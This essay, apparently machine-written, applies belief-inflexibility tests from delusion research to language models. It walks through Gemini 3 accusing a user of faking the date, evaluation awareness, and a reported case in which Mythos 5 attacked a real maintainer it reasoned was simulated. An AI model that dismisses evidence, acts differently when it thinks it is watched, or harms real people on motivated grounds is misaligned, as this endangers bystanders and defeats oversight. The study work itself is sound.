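# Measuring Self-Sealing Reasoning in Language Models with Methods from Delusion Research

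## What self-sealing reasoning is and what belief-inflexibility tests are for

Self-sealing reasoning explains away contrary evidence in a way that would also explain away further contrary evidence. Suppose a shopkeeper suspects a clerk of stealing from the till. One evening the cash matches the receipts, and the shopkeeper concludes that the clerk must have doctored the receipts. That could be true, but if the shopkeeper would draw the same conclusion after every matching count, no number of matching counts could clear the clerk.

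Philosophers know self-sealing reasoning from pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and clinicians know it from people with delusions. It has recently become a question about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because many of them now write out long arguments before they answer, and those arguments can be self-sealing too. Google's Gemini 3 produced an example in November 2025 when reasoning about the date. Delusion researchers already have tests of belief inflexibility, the failure to revise a belief when the evidence calls for it. Self-sealing reasoning is one of several possible causes. The tests might help find models that have stopped updating on evidence, provided that scores mean roughly the same thing for models as for people.

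### Saving a theory from its evidence

In *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1962) traced his interest in the problem to Vienna in 1919, when he was working with Alfred Adler, a psychologist who explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper described to him a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory. Adler explained it at once, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper suspected that Adler had also interpreted each earlier case in the light of the theory and then counted it as further confirmation.

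Popper describes two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who gives his life trying to save it. Adler's theory explains both acts by feelings of inferiority. The murderer needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the rescuer that he dares to attempt a rescue. Because the theory fits both men equally well, observing either one doesn't support it. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend by an amount astronomers could calculate, and the eclipse photographs of 1919 might have shown no such shift.

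Unlike Adler's theory, which was immune to refutation from the start, other theories become immune later, when a prediction fails and their defenders introduce an auxiliary hypothesis, a side assumption that explains the failure and spares the theory. Popper's chapter *Falsifiability*, from *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, lists the ways to defend a theory: add an assumption for the occasion, adjust a definition, doubt the theorist's competence, or doubt the experimenter, if need be by calling him a liar. Popper concedes that doubting the experimenter is sometimes right, for instance when a physicist hears reports of occult phenomena. He also concedes that nobody can tell from a theory's logical form whether it is refutable. One has to look at how its defenders respond when evidence goes against it.

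He accepts an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system easier to test. The standard example is the discovery of Neptune. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, which gave astronomers something to look for. *Here be Dragons* (Boudry, 2011) includes a contrasting example from parapsychology called "catapsi", a supposed static that cancels out psychic powers and that some parapsychologists attribute to sceptical observers. Catapsi can explain any failed experiment, but it gives researchers nothing further to look for.

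Boudry's book, a doctoral thesis that draws on papers he wrote with Johan Braeckman, sorts the protective devices into two kinds. An immunizing strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside to protect a belief system. An epistemic defense mechanism is part of the system's own structure. Conspiracy theories have the built-in kind, since the belief that powerful people are hiding the truth already implies that false evidence will turn up. Boudry admits that the distinction is not sharp, because an excuse brought in from outside can become part of the doctrine.

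Popper's rule can reject a good guess too early because, as the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out, an assumption with no known testable consequences today may acquire some later. Boudry's answer is to look at how people use such an assumption. An astrologer who brings up the stars at the moment of conception only after a prediction from the birth date has failed is using an excuse that nothing constrains. One such episode can justify suspicion if the lack of constraint is obvious, but several make a much better case.

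Psychologists have also studied this behaviour. People seldom just ignore unwelcome evidence. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, which Boudry recounts, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it does not. Each group found more methodological faults in the study that contradicted its view. Finding faults takes skill, and Boudry argues that this makes clever people harder to talk out of a belief once they are committed to it. His example is Don Quixote, who blames his defeats on invisible wizards but talks sensibly about everything except chivalry. Boudry also thinks that such manoeuvres need not involve much conscious deliberation. Researchers can therefore look for the pattern in language models without first settling whether a model has motives.

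### How far evidence should move a belief

To say that someone has failed to update, one needs a standard for how much updating was due. Bayes' rule supplies it. Write H for the belief and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The left side is the odds on the belief after the evidence E, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of E if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false. E is disconfirming evidence if this ratio is below 1, and it leaves the odds unchanged if the ratio is 1.

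Suppose the shopkeeper starts out 90% sure that the clerk steals, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the clerk is honest, the count matches on 90% of evenings, because people sometimes miscount. If the clerk steals, it matches on 30%. The likelihood ratio of a matching count is therefore one third, and if we treat the evenings as independent, each matching count divides the odds by three. The odds are 3 to 1 after the first match, even after the second, and 1 to 3 after the third.

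The excuse is that the clerk may be doctoring the receipts. The shopkeeper thinks a thieving clerk has a 2% chance of being the sort who does this so well that the counts match as often as an honest clerk's would. The table shows how strongly the shopkeeper believes that the clerk steals under three ways of handling this possibility.

| Matching counts in a row | No allowance for doctoring | 2% chance of doctoring, fixed in advance | Doctoring assumed at every match |
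|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 75% | 76% | 90% |
| 2 | 50% | 54% | 90% |
| 3 | 25% | 34% | 90% |
| 5 | 4% | 18% | 90% |

When the chance of doctoring is fixed in advance, the excuse protects the suspicion only in part. As more counts match, the belief falls towards about 15% but no lower, because matching counts rule out every version of the suspicion except the one that includes doctoring, which was improbable from the start. To lower the belief further, the shopkeeper would need a different kind of evidence, such as an outside accountant's check of the receipts. The right-hand column shows self-sealing reasoning in numbers. There the shopkeeper treats doctoring as certain whenever a count matches, with no support except the need to keep the suspicion. The likelihood ratio therefore stays at 1, and matching counts never lower the belief.

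A perfectly rational reasoner may also barely change a belief. If the shopkeeper had watched the clerk on camera and started at 999 to 1, one matching count would lower the belief from 99.9% to 99.7%. And if the clerk does the counting, so that the cash "matches" on 88% of a thief's evenings and 90% of an honest clerk's, the original 90% drops only to 89.8%. So a belief that barely changes doesn't prove that the reasoning is faulty. To judge that, we need to know how strong the case for the belief was beforehand and how strongly the new evidence counted against it.

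Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, uses this framework to define a belief in a conspiracy C as self-insulated if P(C | E) = P(C) for any counter-evidence E the believer could encounter in normal circumstances, which exclude time travel and omniscient oracles. Evidence can leave a rational person's belief unchanged only if the person was already certain or the evidence is irrelevant, meaning equally probable whether the belief is true or false. Certainty about something like a secret plot is hard to justify, so the argument depends on whether the evidence is irrelevant.

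Brian Keeley argued in 1999 that a conspiracy theory's resistance to evidence need not be ad hoc. If conspirators exist, they will plant false evidence, so a believer should expect to encounter it. Napolitano accepts this up to a point, but replies that it covers *all* contrary evidence only when the theory is too vague to predict anything. "Someone plotted the attacks of 11 September and is hiding the truth" is compatible with whatever investigators find. But a shortage of explosive residue counts against the more specific claim that government officials brought the towers down with explosives. A believer can revise the story each time, but then the belief survives because of the revisions. In Napolitano's account, the fault lies in how a person holds a belief, so two people can hold the same theory while only one of them holds it in a self-insulated way. Popper's point about how people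 treat theories that face contrary evidence also implies that a tester has to watch what happens to a belief as evidence arrives, because its content alone can't show whether it is self-insulated.

### Error, confidence, firmness and repetition

Self-sealing reasoning is most easily confused with plain error. Someone who thinks Abidjan is the capital of Ghana, looks in an atlas and changes their answer to Accra was wrong, but their reasoning was not self-sealing. Self-sealing reasoning can also protect a true conclusion, since the clerk may really be a thief. Counting wrong answers therefore will not measure it.

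Self-sealing reasoning concerns how confidence responds to evidence, not how high it is. A person who is 99% sure of a belief may drop to 40% after seeing one good piece of evidence against it, while a person who is 70% sure may stay at 70% whatever evidence they see.

Well-founded firmness is harder to separate from self-sealing reasoning, as the arithmetic above suggests. In *Resistance to Evidence*, the philosopher Mona Simion argues for an obligation to update on evidence that is available and undefeated, where "undefeated" means roughly that nothing else undercuts it. Someone who rejects a document after learning that it is a forgery has not violated that obligation. It is therefore useful to ask whether the reason for rejecting the evidence has independent support, and whether other obtainable evidence would change the belief.

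A respondent may also repeat the old answer without explaining the evidence away. This is belief inflexibility if the evidence called for a change, but the cause could be inattention or, in a model's case, a failure to use the new text at all. To identify the reasoning as self-sealing, an evaluator would need to see the respondent give a reason for dismissing the evidence and then extend that reason to the next piece. A test for self-sealing reasoning therefore needs more than one piece of contrary evidence, preferably from unrelated sources, and a record of how the respondent interpreted each.

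### Delusions and the tests built around them

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the psychiatric definition of a delusion as a belief that a person holds with extraordinary certainty, that resists contrary evidence, and that is often impossible in content. Resistance to evidence has to be part of the definition because everybody holds some false beliefs, and many people hold firm ones, without being ill. A man who is sure that his neighbours listen through the wall, but gives up the idea when he learns that the flat next door is empty, was mistaken. A clinician has more reason to suspect a delusion if he decides that the flat only looks empty to put him off his guard.

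However, even people with delusions, for whom the tests were developed, vary in how inflexible they are. Ward and Garety (2019), in *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions*, review studies in which interviewers asked people with delusions whether they could be mistaken. Typically, about half accepted that they could be, and the rest were inflexible.

The tests come in three kinds, and they observe different things:

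- In the Bias Against Disconfirmatory Evidence task, or BADE task, people read an ambiguous scenario and rate how plausible several interpretations of it are. They rate them again as further facts arrive. The experimenter observes whether ratings fall for the interpretations that the facts rule out.
- In the beads task, people see beads from one of two jars that hold different mixtures of colours, and say when they are ready to name the jar. The experimenter records the draws to decision, the number of beads they ask to see first. This concerns the gathering of evidence before a belief has formed.
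- In the clinical interview, the interviewer asks about the person's own delusion: whether they could be mistaken about it, whether they can think of another explanation, and how they would respond to a hypothetical event that contradicted it.

Researchers developed the BADE task because the interview is designed to examine the delusion itself. They wanted to know whether the same people also neglect disconfirming evidence about neutral matters, which would suggest a general habit of reasoning. The task is a helpful precedent for language models because a tester can write neutral scenarios without first finding a model's equivalent of a delusion.

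None of the three methods was designed specifically to detect self-sealing reasoning. A rating that stays high shows that the evidence did not lower conviction, but it doesn't show why. Deciding after only a few beads shows only haste. The interview comes closest because people may explain how they would deal with a contradiction. A language model that reasons in writing also produces a text in which an excuse may appear.

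### What a model's output can show

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The research post *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* holds that the reasoning process largely shapes the beliefs of such models, so a bias in the reasoning can end up in the conclusion. The post does not rule out reasoning that the model never writes down.

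The post also distinguishes truth-seeking from honesty by imagining a chatbot that someone asks about Copernicus in 1543. The chatbot reasons that the sun-centred theory contradicts the Pope, concludes that the theory is false, and says so. Its answer is honest, but the chatbot never considered the astronomical observations. Self-sealing reasoning can also be completely sincere, so a lie detector would not detect it.

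Belief-inflexibility tests measure a model's expressed belief, meaning the belief or confidence that an observer reads from its output, and do not need to settle disputes about its inner states. The reading depends on the method used. Xu and colleagues measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to its own words, the agreement among its repeated answers to the same question, and the confidence it stated when asked. They called a wrong answer a delusion if the model's confidence in it exceeded the average for correct answers. For the same set of Qwen2.5-7B answers to trivia questions, the share of errors labelled as delusions ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%, depending on the confidence measure.

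Xu and colleagues therefore use "LLM delusion" to mean a wrong answer given with high confidence, which is not the same as resistance to evidence. They found that models tended to reaffirm such answers when prompted to reconsider, but a request to reconsider contains no new facts, so by Bayes' rule it need not change a belief much. They also report that supplying outside information, by retrieving documents or letting several models debate, has some promise as a remedy, which suggests that evidence can correct at least some of these errors. Whether chatbots reinforce delusions in their users is a separate question.

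Adapting the clinical tests to models also raises the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Tests with the same label may measure different properties. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports that training a model to do better on one measure of truth-seeking was useless or harmful about half the time when checked on other measures. The problem also affects research on people. Ward and Garety note that researchers have calculated the BADE score itself in considerably different ways across studies.

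## A model that would not believe the date: Gemini 3 in November 2025

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its public release on 18 November 2025. The model's training data included nothing later than 2024. When he told it that the year was 2025, it rejected the claim and accused him of trying to trick it. TechCrunch reported the exchange from Karpathy's posts on X in *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* (2025), which the news site BusinessGhana republished.

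Karpathy showed the model news articles, images and Google search results to prove the date. Gemini 3 replied that he was gaslighting it with AI-generated fakes. It described "dead giveaways" in the images that supposedly proved this, and so treated the images as evidence against Karpathy.

Eventually he noticed that he had forgotten to switch on the model's Google Search tool, so it could not look anything up. Once he turned the tool on, Gemini 3 searched, found that the headlines he had shown it were true, and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong." It also apologised for gaslighting him.

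Karpathy had already shown the model search results, but much the same information convinced the model only when it came from the tool. The model may have treated the tool's results as something Karpathy could not have tampered with, or Google may have trained it to defer to whatever its tools return. One conversation can't show which explanation is right, but under either one the model's response depended on where the evidence came from as well as on what it contained.

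The previous model had the same problem. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date on its ordinary website but insisted on 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another user attributed the difference to the tools available on the website. A third played along and persuaded the model that they were from the future. The model still held that the year was 2024, and concluded that this user was somehow sending it information from 2025. A model can therefore protect a belief without accusing anyone of lying, by accepting an implausible explanation such as time travel.

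We can't tell from any of this how often such disbelief occurs. Karpathy shared the exchange because it was amusing, and people who told Gemini 3 the date and got a polite acknowledgement had no reason to write about it.

### Blaming the source

The belief that it was 2024 ruled out an article dated 2025 only when combined with an auxiliary hypothesis, that the person showing the article was honest. When the article turned up, Gemini 3 had to give up one of the two, and logic alone doesn't settle which. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2019) uses probability theory to work out how a reasoner should divide the blame between the two. If the central belief was much more probable beforehand than the auxiliary hypothesis, most of the blame falls on the auxiliary hypothesis.

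Suppose the year is either 2024 or 2025, and a model starts with a probability of 0.95 that it is 2024 and, independently, 0.9 that the user is honest. If it is 2024 and the user is honest, an article dated 2025 is almost impossible, so let its probability be 0.001 to allow for a misprint. In the other three cases, let it be 0.5, since a dishonest user could produce such an article in either year and an honest one could easily find one in 2025.

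| Year and user | Probability before | Probability of the article | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, honest | 0.855 | 0.001 | 0.000855 | 0.012 |
| 2024, dishonest | 0.095 | 0.5 | 0.0475 | 0.648 |
| 2025, honest | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.0225 | 0.307 |
| 2025, dishonest | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.034 |

The products add up to 0.073355, and dividing each product by that sum gives the last column. The two rows for 2024 add up to a probability of 0.66, down from 0.95. The two rows for an honest user add up to 0.32, down from 0.9. After one genuine article, the model therefore assigns a probability of 0.68 to the user deceiving it.

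A second article from the same user changes almost nothing. The first one has all but eliminated the case in which it is 2024 and the user is honest. In the three remaining cases another article is equally probable, so it halves all three products and leaves their proportions alone. The belief in 2024 settles at 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045 + 0.005), or 0.655, and a thousand more articles would not lower it further. Gershman takes a general formula for this limit from the philosopher Michael Strevens. In it, h is the central belief, a is the auxiliary hypothesis, and d is evidence whose only effect is to show that h and a are not both true:

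P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

Putting in 0.95 for P(h) and 0.9 for P(a | h) gives 0.655 again.

Suppose the model now runs a search, that it also trusts the search tool at 0.9, and that a dishonest user would have no influence over the tool. If it is 2024, the probability that the tool returns a page dated 2025 is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509. If it is 2025, the probability is 0.5. After the user's first article, the odds on 2024 were about 1.93 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies them by 0.0509 / 0.5, or roughly 0.10, which gives new odds of 0.197 to 1 and a probability of about 0.16 that it is 2024.

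The search result is no more trustworthy than the user's first article, but it has so much effect because the excuse the model used to dismiss the articles doesn't apply to it. Something similar seems to have happened to Karpathy. Gemini 3's reasoning was self-sealing against the evidence he gave it, but other evidence could still change its belief. A tester who only pasted in articles could easily have concluded that nothing would change the model's answer.

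Gershman stresses that rational inference can produce this kind of resistance without motivated reasoning. He also denies that an excuse is bad merely because someone made it up for the occasion. The astronomer Le Verrier saved Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, Neptune. He later proposed another, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist. For Gershman, a good excuse differs from a bad one only in how probable it was beforehand and how well it predicts the evidence. By that standard, the hypothesis that a user forged screenshots is respectable.

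This justifies how the model updated, but not where it started. Developers release models after the training data end, and people use them for months or years afterward. A model whose data stop in 2024 should therefore expect the present to be later than that. If the model had started with a probability of 0.2 that it was 2024, instead of 0.95, and had distrusted the user just as much, one article would have lowered that probability to about 0.02.

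Gemini 3's claim to have found "dead giveaways" is harder to excuse. If the images were genuine, the details it picked out were not signs of forgery. Suppose the model treats one such detail as twice as likely in a fake as in a genuine image. In the example, its probability that the year is 2024 then rises from 0.66 back to 0.78, and a second detail raises it to 0.85. Evidence against the belief has helped restore it, much as Adler took every case he met as confirmation of his theory.

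### Where the disbelief came from

A model can be wrong about the year and still accept a correction, so the outdated year and the disbelief may have different causes. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) compares two ways of finding out what year a model assumes it is. One is to ask the model, and the other is to give it an opening such as "In 1960 there" and see whether it continues in the past tense or in the present or future. Repeating the second test for many years shows where the tense changes.

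The year implied by the verbs forms during pre-training, when the model learns to predict a huge body of text. The stated year becomes consistent only during supervised fine-tuning, a later stage in which the model learns from example answers. Before fine-tuning, the open model OLMo2 gave different years in response to ten differently worded prompts. Afterwards, it gave 2023 for all ten, the year its fine-tuning data mentioned most often.

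Van Adrichem and colleagues then put a new year in the prompt. The year the models stated changed in 94.6% of attempts, but the year implied by their verbs changed in only 1.7%. A model may therefore repeat the date in its instructions while its verbs still imply an earlier one. Gemini 3's refusal to believe the date also seems unusual by comparison. Language models normally assume an outdated year, but the models in this study usually stated the new one once the prompt contained it.

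The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind investigated the disbelief and published the results as an informal update on the forum LessWrong. To measure what they call date confusion, they used 800 prompts that ask a model to summarise documents dated 2026. Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model from the same family, showed the confusion, but the open model Olmo 3 did not. The team wanted to know which part of the training caused the difference.

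They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and fine-tuned the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the answers. Date confusion appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's own data. The confusion therefore had to come from the answers.

The team then mixed the two sets. When they chose the prompts at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of answers by Gemini. Much of the effect came from a small group of prompts that mentioned dates, about 5–10% of the total. The model learned the confusion from a mix of Gemini's answers to that group and Olmo's answers to everything else, but not from the opposite mix.

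Deleting the date prompts had almost no effect on the problem, but replacing the answers about dates with another model's worked. This difference matters a lot in practice for developers. The team thinks date confusion fits the rest of Gemini's persona, so the model still picks it up from other answers, though they are unsure how.

These preliminary results identify the stage at which Gemini 3 Flash learns the disbelief, but they don't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers showed it. Google's models may not be unusual in this. A reader who ran a quick comparison reported under the update that Google's open Gemma models also disbelieve dates, but not much more than Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

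### Suspicion of being tested

Gemini 3 blamed the user in Karpathy's conversation, but in others it has treated the whole situation as fictional. The LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes what happened when the writer of a nonfiction newsletter about AI asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit an issue, then read the summary of its chain of thought. The model's standing instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025. Gemini 3 thought that date was in the future, decided to treat the newsletter as a "purely fictional scenario", and edited it for flow and consistency. It was also sure that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, was not a real model, and in a different chat it denied its own existence.

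An excuse of this kind can explain away far more evidence than an accusation against one user can, because someone who stages a test can also fake the search results. In early 2026, some people who used Gemini 3 with search still saw it reason that the results were simulated, although it usually reached a sensible answer. The table continues the earlier example. In the middle column, the model trusts each channel separately at 0.9. In the right-hand column, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the conversation not being staged. If the conversation is staged, the tester controls every channel.

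| Evidence that it is 2025 | Belief in 2024, separate channels | Belief in 2024, possible staging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One article from the user | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Ten articles from the user | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Ten articles and a search result | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus an item from a third channel | 0.02 | 0.66 |

The search tool no longer helps, because the model treats search results as possibly staged too. If the model assigned a probability of 0.5 to staging, its probability that the year is 2024 would never fall below about 0.90.

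A more extreme case comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents operate computers for long periods. According to another comment on the Google DeepMind update, Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that an intelligent adversary was manipulating its surroundings, and it listed "reality fabrication" among the adversary's methods. An adversary who can fabricate reality could make a button work or fail, so either result would fit the belief.

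Yet models in tests are often right to be suspicious, because testers do fabricate evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran simulated security exercises in which another AI model made up every tool result. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A tester who scored these correct statements as a refusal to accept evidence would have wrongly penalised the model.

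Such suspicion has become very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes the institute's tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model rightly considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure, counting only transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The share was 43%, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) discusses the audit in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour,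 or in which direction.

Telling a model that it is not in a test does little to convince it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models whose instructions described a deployment with real users still put the probability that they were being evaluated at between 15% and 55%. The paper suggests that models may have an innate awareness of evaluation. Another possible explanation is that the models reasonably treated the instructions as weak evidence, since a tester can write "you are talking to real users" as easily as anyone else.

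A model can also be wrong to suspect that a situation is simulated, with serious results. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer unconnected to the exercise, and its reasoning described this person as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the episode in a safe simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 pieces. A test that only asked the model what it believed would therefore have missed the problem.

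The investigators also examined the reasons models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. They listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of them for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often noted that the maintainer's project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. But human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file, so its presence isn't evidence either way.

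We would expect careless reasoning to produce some mistakes in each direction. The model's mistakes all supported the conclusion that let it continue its task, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They describe their evidence about its origin in training as indirect. GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 both wrote that what they were dealing with was not real, but only one of them was right, so a tester also has to examine the grounds for such a suspicion.

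## The graded-evidence scenario task from delusion research

The argument between Karpathy and Gemini 3 mixed the question of what the articles implied about the year with whether Karpathy was honest. Honesty is hardly an issue in the BADE task, because people rate explanations of an invented story and have little reason to think its facts are forged. If they still rate an explanation highly after the facts have ruled it out, distrust of the source is unlikely to be the reason.

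### Why Jenny can't sleep

*The hyper-systemizing hypothesis* (Georgiou, Delfabbro and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the task with a story that begins "Jenny can't fall asleep". People rate the plausibility of four interpretations. Two are lures, which fit the opening well but the later facts badly. In one, Jenny is nervous about an exam the next day, and in the other, she is worried about her ill mother. The true interpretation is that she is excited about Christmas morning, which is one possibility among many when the story opens. The absurd interpretation should be implausible from start to finish, and could be "Jenny is waiting for a bus".

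The next fact is that Jenny can't wait until it is finally morning. This counts against the exam, since nervous students tend to dread the morning, but not decisively, because she might want to get it over with. She might also be waiting for visiting hours at her mother's hospital. So the lures lose ground without dropping out, and people rate all four interpretations again. The last fact should settle the matter. Suppose it is that Jenny keeps thinking about the presents under the tree. Someone who follows the story might give ratings like these, on a scale from 0 to 10:

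| Interpretation | After the first fact | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous about an exam (lure) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Worried about her mother (lure) | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Excited about Christmas (true) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Waiting for a bus (absurd) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike the shopkeeper's example, Jenny's story doesn't include probabilities, so we can't use Bayes' rule to work out whether the exam should end with a rating of 2 or 3. We can use it only to work out whether each rating should rise or fall. The ratings aren't probabilities either, and they don't have to add up to a fixed total. A researcher can therefore say that a final rating of 7 for the exam is too high, but not by how much.

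### Turning the ratings into a score

Lebedev, Acar and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelic drug use and schizotypy in young adults*, write out the formula for a score called evidence integration impairment, or EII. The numbers show which fact the rating follows:

EII = Absurd 1 + Absurd 2 + Absurd 3 + Lure A 3 + Lure B 3 − True 3

Higher scores are worse. The score rises when people take the absurd interpretation seriously at any stage or still believe the lures at the end, and it falls when they end up believing the true interpretation. If each rating is from 0 to 10, the score for one scenario ranges from −10 to 50.

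The table compares four invented respondents. The last column shows a simpler score, the average drop in the two lure ratings from the first fact to the third. A higher score is better.

| Respondent | Absurd, all three ratings | Lures after the first fact | Lures after the third | True after the third | EII | Drop in lures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 1, 1, 0 | 8, 7 | 2, 2 | 9 | −3 | 5.5 |
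| Inflexible | 1, 1, 0 | 8, 7 | 7, 6 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Cautious at first | 1, 1, 0 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 9 | −3 | 1 |
| Answers 5 to everything | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

The inflexible respondent scores 11, but the one who answers 5 to everything scores 20. On EII, a person who may not have read the story therefore looks much worse than one who read it and kept favoring the exam interpretation. This happens because three of the six ratings in the formula concern the absurd interpretation, which even an inflexible reader usually rejects. Someone who picked numbers from 0 to 10 at random would also score 20 on average, and adding more scenarios would only bring their average closer to 20.

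Anyone who gives the same rating every time scores four times that rating. Someone who always answers 0 therefore scores 0, which is close to the flexible respondent's score, even though they did not believe anything at any stage.

The drop in lure ratings has a different weakness. The cautious respondent saw that one fact about a sleepless person doesn't tell us much, so they first rated both lures 3. They ended with the same ratings as the flexible respondent, but because their lure ratings had little room to fall, their drop is 1, the same as the inflexible respondent's. EII avoids this problem by leaving out the first lure ratings, so it measures people's final ratings rather than how much the ratings changed.

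Researchers have used both kinds of score and several others. *Using machine learning to predict persecutory beliefs based on aetiological models* (2025) measures the drop from the first statement to the third. *Belief Inflexibility and Cognitive Biases in Anorexia Nervosa* (2023) also reports an older version, which subtracts the average rating after the second and third statements from the rating after the first. In that paper, a high "BADE score" means someone handles contrary evidence well, whereas a high EII means the opposite. The rating scales also differ. A version for adolescents, used in *Biased and Inflexible Interpretations of Social Situations Predict Affect Intensity and Variability* (2025), uses a scale from 1 to 13. *Measuring bias against disconfirmatory evidence* (2018) argues that the competing methods make studies hard to compare, and proposes a simpler score that keeps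 most of their power to predict delusions.

### From pictures to patients

Todd Woodward, Steffen Moritz and colleagues introduced the task in *The contribution of a cognitive bias against disconfirmatory evidence (BADE) to delusions* (2006), using pictures instead of sentences. The participants were 24 healthy people and 52 patients with schizophrenia or the related schizoaffective disorder, 36 of whom were acutely delusional. All participants rated four written interpretations of a picture and adjusted their ratings as further pictures added context. The pictures were unrelated to the patients' delusions.

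Delusional patients showed more of the bias than patients without delusions, and patients as a whole showed more of it than healthy people. Patients also accepted implausible interpretations more readily than healthy people did, whatever their symptoms. Later researchers called this tendency liberal acceptance and scored it separately from the bias, although EII combines the two.

A patient who paid no attention, or who repeated the previous rating, would also fail to mark down the lures. Moritz and Woodward (2006), in *A generalized bias against disconfirmatory evidence in schizophrenia*, addressed this problem with fragmented pictures of common objects, such as an elephant, that became more complete in up to eight stages. Patients with schizophrenia lowered their ratings of wrong guesses less than healthy people and other psychiatric patients did, but raised their ratings of the right answer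 as much as both groups. Inattention should have affected both kinds of rating, so this is good evidence that the patients had a specific difficulty with giving up wrong guesses.

Low ability is another possible explanation. In *A bias against disconfirmatory evidence is associated with delusion proneness* (2007), Woodward, Buchy and colleagues gave 68 students the BADE task along with tests of memory, mental flexibility and IQ. They used factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together across people. The BADE ratings formed two groups separate from the other tests, one for initial beliefs and one for the use of disconfirming evidence, and only the second correlated with delusion-like ideas. A sample of 68 is small for this kind of analysis, but the result suggests that the task measures more than IQ.

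*Impaired integration of disambiguating evidence in delusional schizophrenia patients* (Sanford, Veckenstedt and colleagues, 2014) used a similar method on four larger groups: schizophrenia patients with severe delusions, schizophrenia patients with few delusions, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and people with no psychiatric illness. The group with obsessive-compulsive disorder was a useful comparison because people with the disorder can have persistent and even bizarre beliefs without being psychotic. Lebedev and colleagues credit Sanford's team with the EII formula.

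The analysis found two components in the ratings. Evidence integration was how far people had taken the later facts into account, and conservatism was a reluctance to give high ratings even when the facts justified them. Only evidence integration distinguished the severely delusional patients, who rated disconfirmed interpretations higher and confirmed ones lower than the other groups did.

Moritz and Woodward had found something slightly different with fragmented pictures, where patients raised their ratings of the right answer normally. The two findings may be compatible, because recognising an elephant is easier than working out why someone can't sleep, and the patient groups also differed. But they leave it unclear whether patients have trouble with disconfirming evidence in particular or with new evidence in general.

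### How large the difference is

*Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions* (McLean, Mattiske and Balzan, 2017) pooled the research, including eight BADE studies. *Reasoning and problem solving* (2022), a summary by the Australian research institute NeuRA, lists their effect sizes. Each is a Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. A positive number means the group named first showed more of the bias.

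| Groups compared | Studies | People | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia with current delusions, healthy people | 7 | 369 | 0.56 | 0.28 to 0.83 |
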